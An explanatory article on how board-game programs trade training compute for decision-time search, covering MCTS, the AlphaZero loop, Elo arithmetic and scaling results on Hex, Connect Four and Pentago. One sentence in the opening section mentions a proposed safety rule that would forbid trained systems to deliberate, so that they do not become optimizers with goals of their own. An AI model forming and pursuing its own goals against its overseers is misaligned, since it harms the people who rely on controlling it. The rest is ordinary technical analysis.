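# Trading training compute for decision-time search in board games

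## The two compute budgets of a game-playing program

Programs that play board games such as chess, Go and Hex use computation at two stages. Before the program plays, its makers train a neural network by having a computer adjust the network's numerical weights, often millions of them, until it evaluates positions well. During a game, the program can use more computation to choose a move by looking ahead through possible moves and replies and evaluating the positions they lead to. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to produce the network, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Test-time compute* is the number of operations used to choose one move after training has ended. It equals the number of positions the program evaluates times the number of operations per evaluation.

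Increasing either the training or the search budget makes a program stronger, so a program with a mediocre network and a long search may play as well as one with an excellent network and hardly any search. The rate at which one budget can replace the other matters to anyone building such a program, and it is also relevant to AI safety. People working in that field have discussed forbidding trained systems to deliberate, to keep them from becoming optimizers with goals of their own. The trade-off between the two budgets gives a rough estimate of how much performance a system would lose under that rule.

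### Policy and value networks

Go has too many possible games for a program to search them all. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo from scratch, estimates that a full-size game has about 361 choices per move and lasts up to 300 moves, which gives something like 361^300 possible lines. A program therefore has to ignore most moves and stop following most lines long before the game ends, and a neural network helps it do both.

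*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its network is written as (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position on the board. The policy, p, gives a probability for each possible move. There are 362 possible moves in Go (every intersection, plus passing) and 4,672 in chess, where the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The value, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player about to move. In a game without draws, a value of +0.2 corresponds to winning 60% of the time.

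The first AlphaGo used one network for the policy and another for the value. Its successor merged them into one network with two outputs (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), but people still speak of a "policy network" and a "value network".

Such a network can play without any search in two ways. The first is to evaluate the current position once and play the move with the highest probability. The second is to evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move that leads to the best value, which in Go can take about 361 evaluations for one move. Both are described as playing "without search", but they differ enough in compute that it is worth checking which one is meant.

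### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

The usual way to search with these networks is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006. It grows a tree of future positions, rooted at the current position, in small steps called simulations or nodes. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) lists four operations in the classic version: select, expand, playout and backup. In the playout, the program made random moves until the game ended and recorded who won. "Monte Carlo" refers to this random sampling. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the value network's estimate instead of a playout, but their search is still called MCTS.

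For every move in the tree the program keeps a prior probability P (from the policy network), a visit count N, and an average value Q over all the simulations that have passed through the move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, give the selection rule. At each position the program takes the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N),

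where c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The term after Q is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits pile up.

Take an invented position with three legal moves, after 16 simulations, with c = 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | +0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
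| B | 0.3 | 5 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The seventeenth simulation runs as follows.

- **Select.** B has the highest score, so the simulation goes down B. It applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, and so on down the tree, until it comes to a position that the tree does not yet contain.
- **Expand.** The program adds that position to the tree, with an empty record for each legal move from it.
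- **Evaluate.** The network runs once on the new position. Its policy output fills in the priors for the new moves. Its value output, seen from the side of the player choosing at the root, is say +0.50.
- **Back up.** The program carries +0.50 back along the path to the root, switching the sign at every other level because one player's gain is the other's loss. B now has six visits, and its average rises from 0.20 to (5 × 0.20 + 0.50) / 6 = 0.25.

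The eighteenth simulation will go down B again. If the network had returned −0.70, B's average would have dropped to 0.05 and the search would have gone down A instead.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. Visit counts are more reliable than average values, since a move with a single visit can have a high average by luck.

Each simulation normally requires one network evaluation, so test-time compute is roughly the number of simulations times the compute needed to run the network once. Counting positions alone can be very misleading. Silver and colleagues reported a chess match in which AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions per second, while Stockfish, a conventional engine whose evaluation requires much less compute, searched 70 million. AlphaZero won the match without losing a game.

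### The AlphaZero loop

After a search, the share of visits that each move received forms a new set of probabilities, usually written π. In most positions π is a better guide to play than the policy p with which the search began. The AlphaGo Zero paper calls MCTS a "policy improvement operator" for this reason, and the training method rests on it:

1. The program plays games against itself, running a full search before every move and choosing moves according to π.
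2. It stores each position together with π and the final result z (+1, 0 or −1).
3. It adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. It goes back to playing, now with the better network guiding the search.

Training minimizes (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The other term is smallest when the policy matches the search. If the network gave move B a probability of 0.3 and the search spent 60% of its visits on B, training pushes the 0.3 towards 0.6, and the next search of a similar position starts from the higher probability. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang describes the effect as if the first 1,000 simulations had moved into the network, so that the next 1,000 build on them. He also grants that the improvement is a heuristic. A search can be worse than the policy it started from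 when the value estimates are poor or there are few simulations.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently arrived at much the same loop for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a policy network to imitate a plain MCTS that used 10,000 simulations per move and no network. After about 400,000 example positions, the network on its own won 87 of 162 games against that search, statistically a draw, using one evaluation per move instead of 10,000 simulations. The search was not a strong player by later standards.

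The loop also makes the two budgets harder to separate, because most training compute goes to search. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess and ran 800 simulations for every move. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to update the network. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) leave the updates out of their compute count, since their programs ran the network forward about 2,000 times for each update step. So even when a program trained in this loop plays without search, its weights come from billions of earlier searches.

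### Measuring strength with Elo

To say that two programs are equally strong, one needs a scale. Elo ratings, which come from tournament chess, predict the score of player i against player j from the difference between their ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rj − ri)/400)).

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Suppose a program rated 1,700 meets one rated 1,500. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, so E = 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger program should collect about 76 points, for instance from 70 wins, 12 draws and 18 losses. A gap of 400 points gives 10/11, which is odds of 10 to 1. (The AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers print the formula with the exponential function where the power of ten should be. The AlphaGo Zero paper's own remark that 200 points mean a 75% chance of winning fits only the version above.)

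Neumann and Gros explain that when Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a player's underlying "strength" grows as a power of compute. An Elo rating is 400 times the logarithm of this strength, and the ratio of two players' expected scores equals the ratio of their strengths. If Elo rises by 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the exponent is 1, so a program with twice its opponent's compute is expected to score two thirds of the points.

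Elo also puts different kinds of improvement on one scale. Anthony and colleagues found that doubling the simulations of their plain Hex search gave it a 56% score against the original, a gain of about 42 Elo. Guiding the search with the trained policy network halved its speed but gave it a 97% score, a gain of roughly 600 Elo, which is far more than the plain search would gain by using the same extra time to double its simulations.

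One weakness of the Elo scale is that only differences between ratings are meaningful, so adding the same amount to every rating in a pool leaves the predicted results unchanged. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, describes a more serious weakness. Elo assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so the ratings would be worthless among rock-paper-scissors players. Frequent draws, as in top-level chess, also bring ratings closer together.

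### The exchange rate

Suppose that, over some range, Elo rises by *a* points for every tenfold increase in training compute and by *b* points for every tenfold increase in test-time compute:

Elo = a × log10(training compute) + b × log10(test-time compute) + constant.

Researchers normally measure *a* along the compute frontier, the best strength that any trained program reaches at each level of training compute, so that a badly chosen network size does not distort it. Multiplying training compute by ten gains the program *a* Elo points. Each factor of ten of search is worth *b* points, so the program can give up a/b factors of ten of search without getting weaker, and this ratio is the exchange rate. On a chart with both kinds of compute on logarithmic axes, all the combinations that give the same Elo lie on a straight line with slope −a/b. The unit of the rating cancels out, which helps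 with chess because the rate does not change if draws shrink *a* and *b* in the same proportion.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the training adds *a* = 400 points and ten times the search adds *b* = 200. The rate, *a*/*b*, is 2, so ten times the training replaces a hundred times the search. If one run of the network uses 10^7 FLOP, a program with 10^18 FLOP of training that searches 1,000 simulations spends 10^10 FLOP per move. A program with 10^19 FLOP of training and a network of the same size would be 400 points stronger with the same search. Cutting its search to 10 simulations, or 10^8 FLOP per move, removes those 400 points and makes the two programs equally strong. Measured rates can be lower. On Hex, Jones found that ten times the training replaced about fifteen times the search, a rate of roughly 1.2.

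### Rate, span and total bill

An exchange rate between training and search compute is the slope of the equal-strength curve at a single point. It doesn't determine how far the trade can go or whether the trade saves computation overall, though people often infer both from it.

The *span* of the trade is how far it can go. In the invented example, another threefold increase in training, to about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in all, brings the program down to a single network evaluation per move. After that there is no search left to give up, and further training can only make the program stronger. The span is thus a factor of 1,000 in search against about 30 in training. A larger network shortens it. If the extra training had gone into a network that costs 10^8 FLOP to run, the program would have reached a single evaluation per move after the first tenfold increase. Near perfect play, increasing either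 budget no longer helps. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros saw the straight line break off as their programs came close to a perfect solver. Between these limits, the curve may not stay straight, and a rate measured between 1,000 simulations and 100 may not hold between 10 and 1.

A program's total compute is its training compute plus its test-time compute per move multiplied by the number of moves it will ever play. Jones had expected test-time compute to be much smaller than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. His explanation is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. In the invented example, the extra training takes 9 × 10^18 FLOP and saves just under 10^10 FLOP per move, so it reduces total compute only after about 900 million moves, or some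 23 million games at 40 moves each. A program built for one tournament should therefore use search instead of the extra training, even at an exchange rate of 2. A program that plays a million games a day on a website would save as much compute as the extra training used in a little over three weeks.

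## Hex: the trade measured directly

Only one published experiment appears to have varied both training and search compute on the same game, with the same training method, and charted which combinations play equally well. Jones ran it in 2021, mainly to learn whether researchers without a large laboratory's budget can predict the results of expensive experiments from a series of cheap ones, by shrinking the problem as well as the network. The trade-off between training and search was an additional finding, to which he gave two charts and a few paragraphs.

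### The game, the networks and the ratings

Two players play Hex on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. One owns the top and bottom edges, and the other owns the left and right. They take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, stones never move, and the first player to join their own two edges with an unbroken chain wins. Draws are impossible because a full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one side. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could make the problem harder by adding one row and one column at a time. He used every size from 3×3 to 9×9.

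He stopped at 9×9 because it is the largest board on which MoHex plays perfectly, and having a perfect opponent matters for the ratings, as explained below. MoHex is an MCTS-based Hex program that *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes as a winner of Computer Olympiad championships.

Jones trained about 200 small networks with the AlphaZero loop, varying their depth, width and length of training. The smallest had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He kept almost everything else fixed, including a search of 64 nodes before every move of the training games, where AlphaZero had used 800. The networks were fully connected, meaning that every neuron in a layer takes input from every neuron in the layer before, so they started with no information about which cells are neighbours. DeepMind's networks for Go and chess,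 by contrast, apply the same small filters all over the board, which builds in its geometry. The players in the study are about 2,800 snapshots of the networks that Jones saved during training.

Every snapshot played 1,024 games against every other snapshot for the same board size, half with each colour. That comes to more than half a billion games, even if the snapshots were spread evenly over the seven sizes. For two evenly matched players, 1,024 games measure the win rate to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error), or 11 Elo, so chance adds little error to each pairing's result.

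Jones set the zero point of the ratings by having the best agents play MoHex, which served as the perfect player. The first player can always force a win in Hex, so two perfect players who take turns moving first each win half their games. The best agents split their games evenly with MoHex, so Jones set their rating to 0. Every weaker agent has a negative rating, which shows how far it is from perfect play. Nobody can do this for full-size Go or chess, because neither game has a perfect player to compare with.

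### How strength rises with training

On every board size, the compute frontier that Jones measured has the same simple shape. It is flat at first, while the agents play no better than at random, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and goes flat again at perfect play. One formula describes the climb on all seven boards, with n for the board's side length:

Elo = 510 × log10(training FLOP) − 430 × n − 4,400.

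The rating cannot go above 0 or below the level of random play, which is 570 − 270 × n in the fit.

The slope is 510 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute, which Jones rounds to 500. To find the compute that perfect play requires, set the formula to zero. On the 9×9 board,

log10(training FLOP) = (4,400 + 430 × 9) / 510 = 16.2,

which is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. A graphics card sustaining 10^13 operations per second would get through that in under half an hour. The same calculation for 3×3 gives 1.4 × 10^11. Each additional row and column adds 430/510, or 0.84, to the logarithm, so perfect play takes about 7 times as much compute at each step, and over the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 the requirement grows by a factor of more than 100,000.

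At the lower end, random play on 9×9 sits at −1,860 Elo, and training starts to help at around 4 × 10^12 FLOP. Going from random to perfect play therefore takes an increase of about 3.6 orders of magnitude in training compute. The paper's text and its fitted constants are inconsistent at this end. According to the text, each step up in board size adds 500 Elo to the gap between random and perfect play and quadruples the compute at which agents begin to improve. The constants give 270 Elo and a factor of about 2. The mismatch doesn't affect the exchange rate, but it matters for applying the formula to weak agents.

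The main result was that strength at a given amount of compute falls predictably as the board grows, so a researcher can forecast strength on large boards from measurements on small ones.

### The same networks with more and less search

Until then, the agents had used 64 nodes per move in both training and rating games. Jones then took snapshots of agents trained on the 9×9 board and, without further training, rated them again with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. With one node, an agent plays from a single policy evaluation.

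Each snapshot's rating follows an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve as its search grows. The first few nodes add little, then the rating climbs steeply and levels off. Better networks have higher curves. Getting past a poor network's plateau therefore requires a better network, at least within 512 nodes.

To find the exchange rate between training and test-time compute, Jones took a rating, such as −500, and found every combination of snapshot and tree size that reached it. For each amount of training compute, Jones kept the combination that used the least test-time compute. On a chart with both kinds of compute on logarithmic axes, these combinations lie close to a straight line, and other ratings give roughly parallel lines. Along each line, a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the test-time compute needed by a factor of about fifteen, until the search is down to a single node.

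Neighbouring points on such a line often belong to different networks, so moving along it often means switching networks and adjusting the search to suit. This explains how a collection of S-shaped curves can produce straight lines. The rate therefore applies to a developer who can still choose what to train. Someone who has a finished network and wants to know what a longer search would add has to look at that network's curve.

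Ten times the training compute replaces about 15 times the test-time compute (1.18 factors of ten, since log10(15) is 1.18). Conversely, ten times the test-time compute replaces about 7 times the training compute (10^(1/1.18), or 0.85 factors of ten). In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord cites Jones among others for the looser rule that ten times the test-time compute is often worth between 0.5 and 1 factors of ten of training. Jones's figure of 0.85 is towards the top of that range.

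If a tenfold increase in training adds 500 Elo points and the rate is 1.18, then a tenfold increase in search should add 500/1.18, or about 425 points. Doubling the search should add 128 points, enough to score 68% against the original. This is about three times what a doubling added to the plain Hex search of Anthony and colleagues.

The 425 is inferred and probably too high. Along the frontier, the best networks get larger as well as better trained, and a larger network uses more FLOP for each of its 64 nodes, so some of the 500 points per tenfold increase in training comes from extra test-time compute. If the cost of running the best network grew with the square root of training compute, a tenfold increase in training would also multiply test-time compute by √10, which is half of a tenfold increase on a log scale. Then 500 = a + b/2, where a and b are the separate gains from tenfold increases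 in training and search. With a = 1.18 × b, this gives about 350 points for training and 300 for search. This problem doesn't affect the exchange rate, which Jones read directly off the equal-strength lines. The S-shaped curves are another reason for caution, because search on any one network adds far more than the average in the steep part and almost nothing at the ends.

### The training needed to remove a search

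At a rate of 1.18, replacing a 64-node search with a single evaluation requires about 34 times as much training, provided the network stays the same size. Going from 64 nodes to one is a cut of log10(64) = 1.81 factors of ten. Dividing by 1.18 gives 1.54, and 10^1.54 is about 34. According to the frontier formula, an agent with 10^14 FLOP of training and a 64-node search has a rating of about −1,130 on the 9×9 board. To play as well from a single evaluation, it would need about 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP of training. For comparison, with 49 times the training, a 64-node agent could move up two board sizes and stay as close to perfect play.

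For a 512-node search the cut is 2.71 factors of ten, which divided by 1.18 gives 2.30, or about 200 times the training.

Extra training often goes into a larger network, however, which raises the minimum test-time compute. Jones counts test-time compute in FLOP, and a program has to evaluate its network at least once. If one evaluation of the new network uses as much compute as four nodes did with the old one, replacing a 64-node search with that evaluation reduces test-time compute by a factor of 16 instead of 64. According to the equal-strength line, a 16-fold reduction takes only about 11 times the training compute.

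| Search removed | Cost of one evaluation | Training needed | Test-time compute falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 nodes | unchanged | 34 times | 64 times |
| 64 nodes | 4 times higher | 11 times | 16 times |
| 512 nodes | unchanged | 200 times | 512 times |
| 512 nodes | 4 times higher | 62 times | 128 times |

The rows with an unchanged network apply to a developer who wants to use as little compute per move as possible. A developer who only wants to remove the tree search, and accepts more compute per evaluation, needs less training. The factor of four is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the larger network suits the new training budget. A network that is too large for its training budget learns from too few games and performs below the frontier.

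The 512-node rows are also less well supported. At 425 Elo per tenfold, a 512-node search would add about 1,150 points, more than half the distance between random and perfect play on this board. A table from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, reproduced in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, puts the span of the trade for MCTS at no more than 1.6 orders of magnitude (40 times) in either training or inference compute, shrinking suddenly towards zero near perfect performance. By that estimate, the 34-fold increase in training is close to the limit, and the 200-fold increase is an extrapolation beyond it.

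### Why one budget can replace the other

Jones contrasts searching one position with training for all of them, and the two tasks differ enormously in scale. Each of the 81 cells can be empty or hold a stone of either colour, so there are up to 3^81 arrangements (about 4 × 10^38), though many of them can never occur in a game. A 64-node search covers 64 positions, all close to the one in play, and its result is of no use once the game is over. Jones puts one evaluation of one of his networks at about 500,000 FLOP, so a 64-node search takes about 3 × 10^7 FLOP. The training that replaces it in the example above takes 3.3 × 10^15 FLOP, a hundred million times as much, but improves the agent's play in every position it will face.

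This explains well why the two budgets differ so much in size, but it doesn't explain the exchange rate. We know only from the measurement that ten times the training replaces fifteen times the search, rather than three or a hundred times, and that the rate stays the same along the line. Neither fact follows from the contrast between one position and many.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) provides some evidence about the mechanism. Lovering, Forde and colleagues tested Jones's trained networks for concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. One is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them, so that if the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect through the other. They found that the tree search discovers such concepts before the network learns to encode them. This fits how the AlphaZero loop works. Early in training, an agent has to search to find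 out that a bridge holds. Later it can recognize the pattern in a single evaluation and use the nodes it once needed for the bridge to search something else.

Jones also offers a toy model for the effect of compute on winning. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. In general, a player with compute C1 beats a player with compute C2 with probability C1/(C1 + C2), which is the Elo formula with a slope of exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. In the model, a Hex player has a pool of candidate strategies proportional in size to its compute and uses the best one.

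The measured frontier is somewhat steeper than the model predicts. At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute, a player with twice the compute wins 70% of the time, and one with ten times as much wins 95%, compared with the model's 91%. Jones says that, on his evidence, the resemblance to the model may be just luck. That seems right, because many other processes would also give a win rate near two thirds for a doubling of compute.

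### How far the result can be trusted

The largest gap is that Jones measured the trade on only one board size. He measured the training frontier on seven boards and could check that its slope was the same on all of them, but the equal-strength lines come from 9×9 only. A larger board has more moves to consider at each turn and longer games, and it isn't obvious whether that favours search or training. The paper is about extrapolating from small boards to large ones, but without the same measurement on, say, 5×5 and 7×7, there is no trend in the trade to extrapolate. Neumann and Gros have measured how strength grows with compute in other games, but how far Jones's slopes carry over to those games is a separate question.

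The design of Jones's networks may also matter. They are fully connected, so they must learn from examples that a pattern means the same thing in one corner as in another. The search is given the rules, so it generates legal moves and recognizes finished games exactly. A network with the board's geometry built in would probably need less training to reach a given strength. If it reduced training compute by the same proportion at every strength, the equal-strength lines would shift sideways and keep their slope, but nobody has shown that the reduction would be uniform.

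Jones also never varied the search used in training. All his networks learned to imitate 64-node searches. Training with 512 nodes per move would take about eight times as much compute per game but give the networks better targets to learn from, and they might then lose less strength when they play without search.

Ratings cannot rise past perfect play, so the plateau at the top of each S-shaped curve may reflect that ceiling as much as the limits of search. Elo also depends only on who wins. Lovering and colleagues show that AlphaZero agents on Hex often waste moves, which doesn't lower their Elo as long as they still win.

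Elo ratings assume transitivity, meaning that the players form no rock-paper-scissors cycles, and this assumption matters a great deal for the 9×9 scale. The scale's full range of 1,860 points corresponds to odds of about 45,000 to 1, which a match of 1,024 games can't measure, so the ratings have to add up the distance between the weakest and strongest agents over the players in between. That sum could be wrong if agents had weaknesses against particular opponents. A complete round robin makes it possible to test for this by comparing each pair's actual win rate with the one their ratings predict. Jones checked his agents for non-transitivity in an appendix and kept Elo as his measure. Anchoring the scale to MoHex helps at the top, where a rating of 0 has a meaning that doesn't depend on the other agents.

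Fifteen is a round figure, and the estimated training needed to remove a search is sensitive to it. If ten times the training replaced ten times the search, removing 64 nodes would take 64 times the training. If it replaced twenty times the search, removing them would take 24 times the training. A range of about 20 to 70 times, for the same network, is a fairer summary of what the Hex data imply than 34.

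### Later work on the Hex data

No study up to late 2026 appears to have repeated the trade-off experiment, on Hex or on any other game. The closest thing is a reanalysis of one of the test-time curves. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a general formula for how performance changes with scale. With one bend in the curve, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f).

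Here x is the quantity being scaled and y is the performance. On logarithmic axes, y − a follows a nearly straight line with slope −c0 until x comes near d, then bends into another straight line with slope −(c0 + c1). The constant f sets how gradual the bend is, and a is the limit y approaches as x grows.

Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula to the smaller searches on Jones's curve for a network with two layers of 128 neurons, and found that it accurately predicted the ratings with larger searches. This mildly supports the idea that the gains from search are regular enough to forecast. But if the tree sizes double from 1 to 512, the curve has only ten points, and the formula has six adjustable constants. Caballero and colleagues note that with enough bends the formula can fit any smooth curve, so it has to be judged by its predictions, and here those cover a few points for one small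 network. They also did not examine how the curve changes with training, which is necessary for working out an exchange rate between training and search.

Their conversion from nodes to FLOP looks wrong. They use about 4.12 million FLOP per node, eight times what Jones gives for a larger network. A network of this shape has roughly 64,000 weights, and 64 × 64,000 is 4.1 million, so they may have used the cost of a complete 64-node search as the cost of one node. On a logarithmic axis, the error only shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape, but the number isn't reliable enough for calculating a budget.

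*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Gumbel AlphaZero, a newer variant of AlphaZero, with KLENT, a method whose networks estimate the value of each move. Networks trained with KLENT also get stronger with more simulations at test time, so the benefit of search isn't limited to networks from the standard AlphaZero loop. All the networks share one architecture, so thinking time was proportional to the number of simulations, and node counts were a fair basis for comparison. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) covers a much wider range of search in chess. It reports a network that rises from 1,658 Elo without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, an average gain of about 320 points per tenfold increase in searches.

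The regret-guided search study trained Hex agents for an 11×11 board, two sizes up from Jones's largest. Its AlphaZero baseline beat MoHex in 83.6% of games, and its improved method beat it in 91.1%. Jones's formula predicts that perfect play on that board would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP of training, but win rates this high show that MoHex no longer plays perfectly at that size. Anyone extending the trade-off experiment to larger boards would therefore lose the fixed zero point and have to use relative ratings, as researchers already do in Go and chess.

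## Connect Four and Pentago: how far the Hex slopes carry over

Jones hoped to see whether strength grows with compute in other games as it does in Hex. Neumann and Gros tested this the following year by training AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago. In both games, Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but less than half as steeply as in Hex.

### The agents and the solvers

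In Connect Four, players drop discs into the seven columns of an upright grid, and the first to line up four wins. In Pentago, a player places a marble on a 6×6 board and then turns one of its four quadrants by 90 degrees, aiming for five in a row. A Connect Four player has at most 7 moves to choose from, and a game lasts about 25 moves. A Pentago player has up to 288 (36 cells times 8 rotations), but games last only about 17 moves.

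The networks were fully connected, like those in the Hex study, but all had the same depth and varied only in width, from 4 to 256 neurons per hidden layer. Neumann and Gros trained each configuration with six random seeds and ran 300 simulations per move in both training and rating games. They rated 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. They deliberately did little tuning and kept most of the defaults of OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms.

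Agents trained the same way may share weaknesses that games among themselves would not reveal. Connect Four has a solver that plays perfectly, and the largest agents came within 10 Elo points of it. Neumann and Gros also made a range of weaker opponents by adding randomness to the solver's moves. When they rated the agents only on games against these solvers, strength grew with network size at almost the same rate as in games among the agents. For Pentago, they had to build a nearly perfect opponent, so they gave their best agent ten times as many simulations and had it play perfect moves from a four-terabyte database in the first half of the game.

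### From an Elo slope to a power law

Because Elo is 400 times the logarithm of a player's strength γ, a slope of c points for every tenfold increase in some resource X gives, leaving out constants,

400 × log10(γ) = c × log10(X), so γ is proportional to X^(c/400).

The exponent c/400, written α, is enough to predict results. A player with X1 of the resource should score

1 / (1 + (X2/X1)^α)

against a player with X2. Only the ratio of the two amounts matters.

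For training compute, Neumann and Gros found α = 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, which is 0.55 × 400 = 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. The Hex slope of 510 points corresponds to an α of about 1.3. Averaging over the six random seeds instead of taking the best run hardly changed their exponent. For Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, they found α = 0.37, but their largest Oware networks trained badly, so that figure is less reliable.

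| Game | Exponent | Elo per tenfold training | Score with 2 times the compute | Score with 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 510 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% | 70% |

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that independent sampling, where a system makes many separate attempts, has an exponent of 1, which means it gains exactly 400 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. Jones's toy model has the same slope. The slopes for Connect Four, Pentago and Oware are well below this, so Hex's near match with it looks more like luck.

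The weakest Connect Four agent was almost 1,200 points below the solver. At 220 points per tenfold increase in training compute, closing that gap would take about 280,000 times as much compute, if the slope stays constant. At the Hex slope, it would take about 225 times as much.

When training is long enough that only network size limits the agent, playing strength grows with the number of parameters N with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, or about 350 Elo points for ten times the parameters. Along the compute frontier, strength grows as C^0.55 in training compute C and as N^0.88 in network size, so the best N for a given training budget grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the training compute, the network should therefore be about 4 times larger and learn from about 2.4 times as many positions. The best agents in both games fit this prediction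 well.

### What counts as training compute

Neumann and Gros calculate training compute as

C = S × T × F × D.

S is the number of update steps, T the number of simulations per move, F the FLOP for one run of the network, and D the number of new positions that self-play must produce before each update. With their settings, D is about 6,550, S is 10,000 and T is 300, giving about 2 × 10^10 runs of the network. If one run takes 10^5 FLOP, the total is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. The formula leaves out the update steps, which take little compute by comparison.

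Because T is a factor in C, doubling the search during training doubles the training compute. But T was 300 throughout, so the 220-point slope measures the effect of putting extra compute into larger networks and more games. We can't tell from these data how much a deeper search during training would have helped. Neumann and Gros list the number of simulations among the settings most likely to change their exponents.

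### Why Hex might be steeper

Neumann and Gros say the reason for the gap is unclear. They suggest it may come from the different kinds of game or from how the networks were scaled. Jones increased depth and width together, while they varied only width.

Several other differences could contribute. Jones adapted his search and training settings to small networks and found that his agents did best with an exploration constant of about 1/16, while Neumann and Gros used 2. Connect Four and Pentago, unlike Hex, can end in draws, which bring ratings closer together. Neumann and Gros also had agents choose moves with some randomness in the rating games so that two agents would not repeat the same game, which can shrink rating differences. The rating method alone probably can't explain the gap, though. When Jones rated his agents only by their games against one top agent, the Hex slope was 600 instead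 of 510, a much smaller change than the one from 510 to 220.

The training set-up looks like a more likely explanation. *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reported an earlier set of shorter runs, with size exponents of 0.35 for Connect Four and 0.65 for Pentago. Adding a third hidden layer and doubling the number of update steps raised the Connect Four exponent to 0.43. Neumann and Gros believed at the time that even the largest networks had trained for long enough. With 10,000 steps instead of 2,000, and a somewhat different network, the exponents became 0.88 and 0.87. The Connect Four exponent had therefore risen by a factor of 2.5, about the size of the gap between Connect Four and Hex, and the large difference between Connect Four and Pentago had almost disappeared. These exponents are for size, not compute, but they make it hard to treat 0.55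 as a property of Connect Four itself.

Recent work on video games also gives reason for caution. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents without search on two single-player games and rated them by comparing their scores on the same levels. Ratings rose by 241 and 224 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute. These slopes are probably close to 220 by coincidence, given how different the games and ratings are. Lines fitted to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP overestimated the ratings at 10^19 FLOP by about 80 points in both games, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law holds for every environment.

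### Zipf's law and where the scaling fails

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) tries to explain why strength follows a power law by looking at how often each position comes up. Under Zipf's law, best known from word counts, the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n^k, with k close to 1. A game's branching alone produces roughly this pattern. If players choose at random among b moves each turn, every move multiplies the number of possible positions by b and makes each one b times rarer. In the training games for Connect Four and Pentago, k was between 0.8 and 1.0.

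Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models learn separate small tasks in order of frequency, each taking up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, errors fall as a power of network size. The AlphaZero agents fit the claim about frequency, since they evaluate common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though common positions come early in the game and take a conventional solver far longer to work out.

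Neumann and Gros also varied the randomness of the trained agents' moves. This changed both the frequency distribution and the size exponent, over a range where the agents remained just as likely to choose an optimal move. They conclude that the distribution of positions affects the exponent. If so, an exponent like 0.88 depends partly on how the rating games are played, which is another reason not to compare slopes from different studies too closely.

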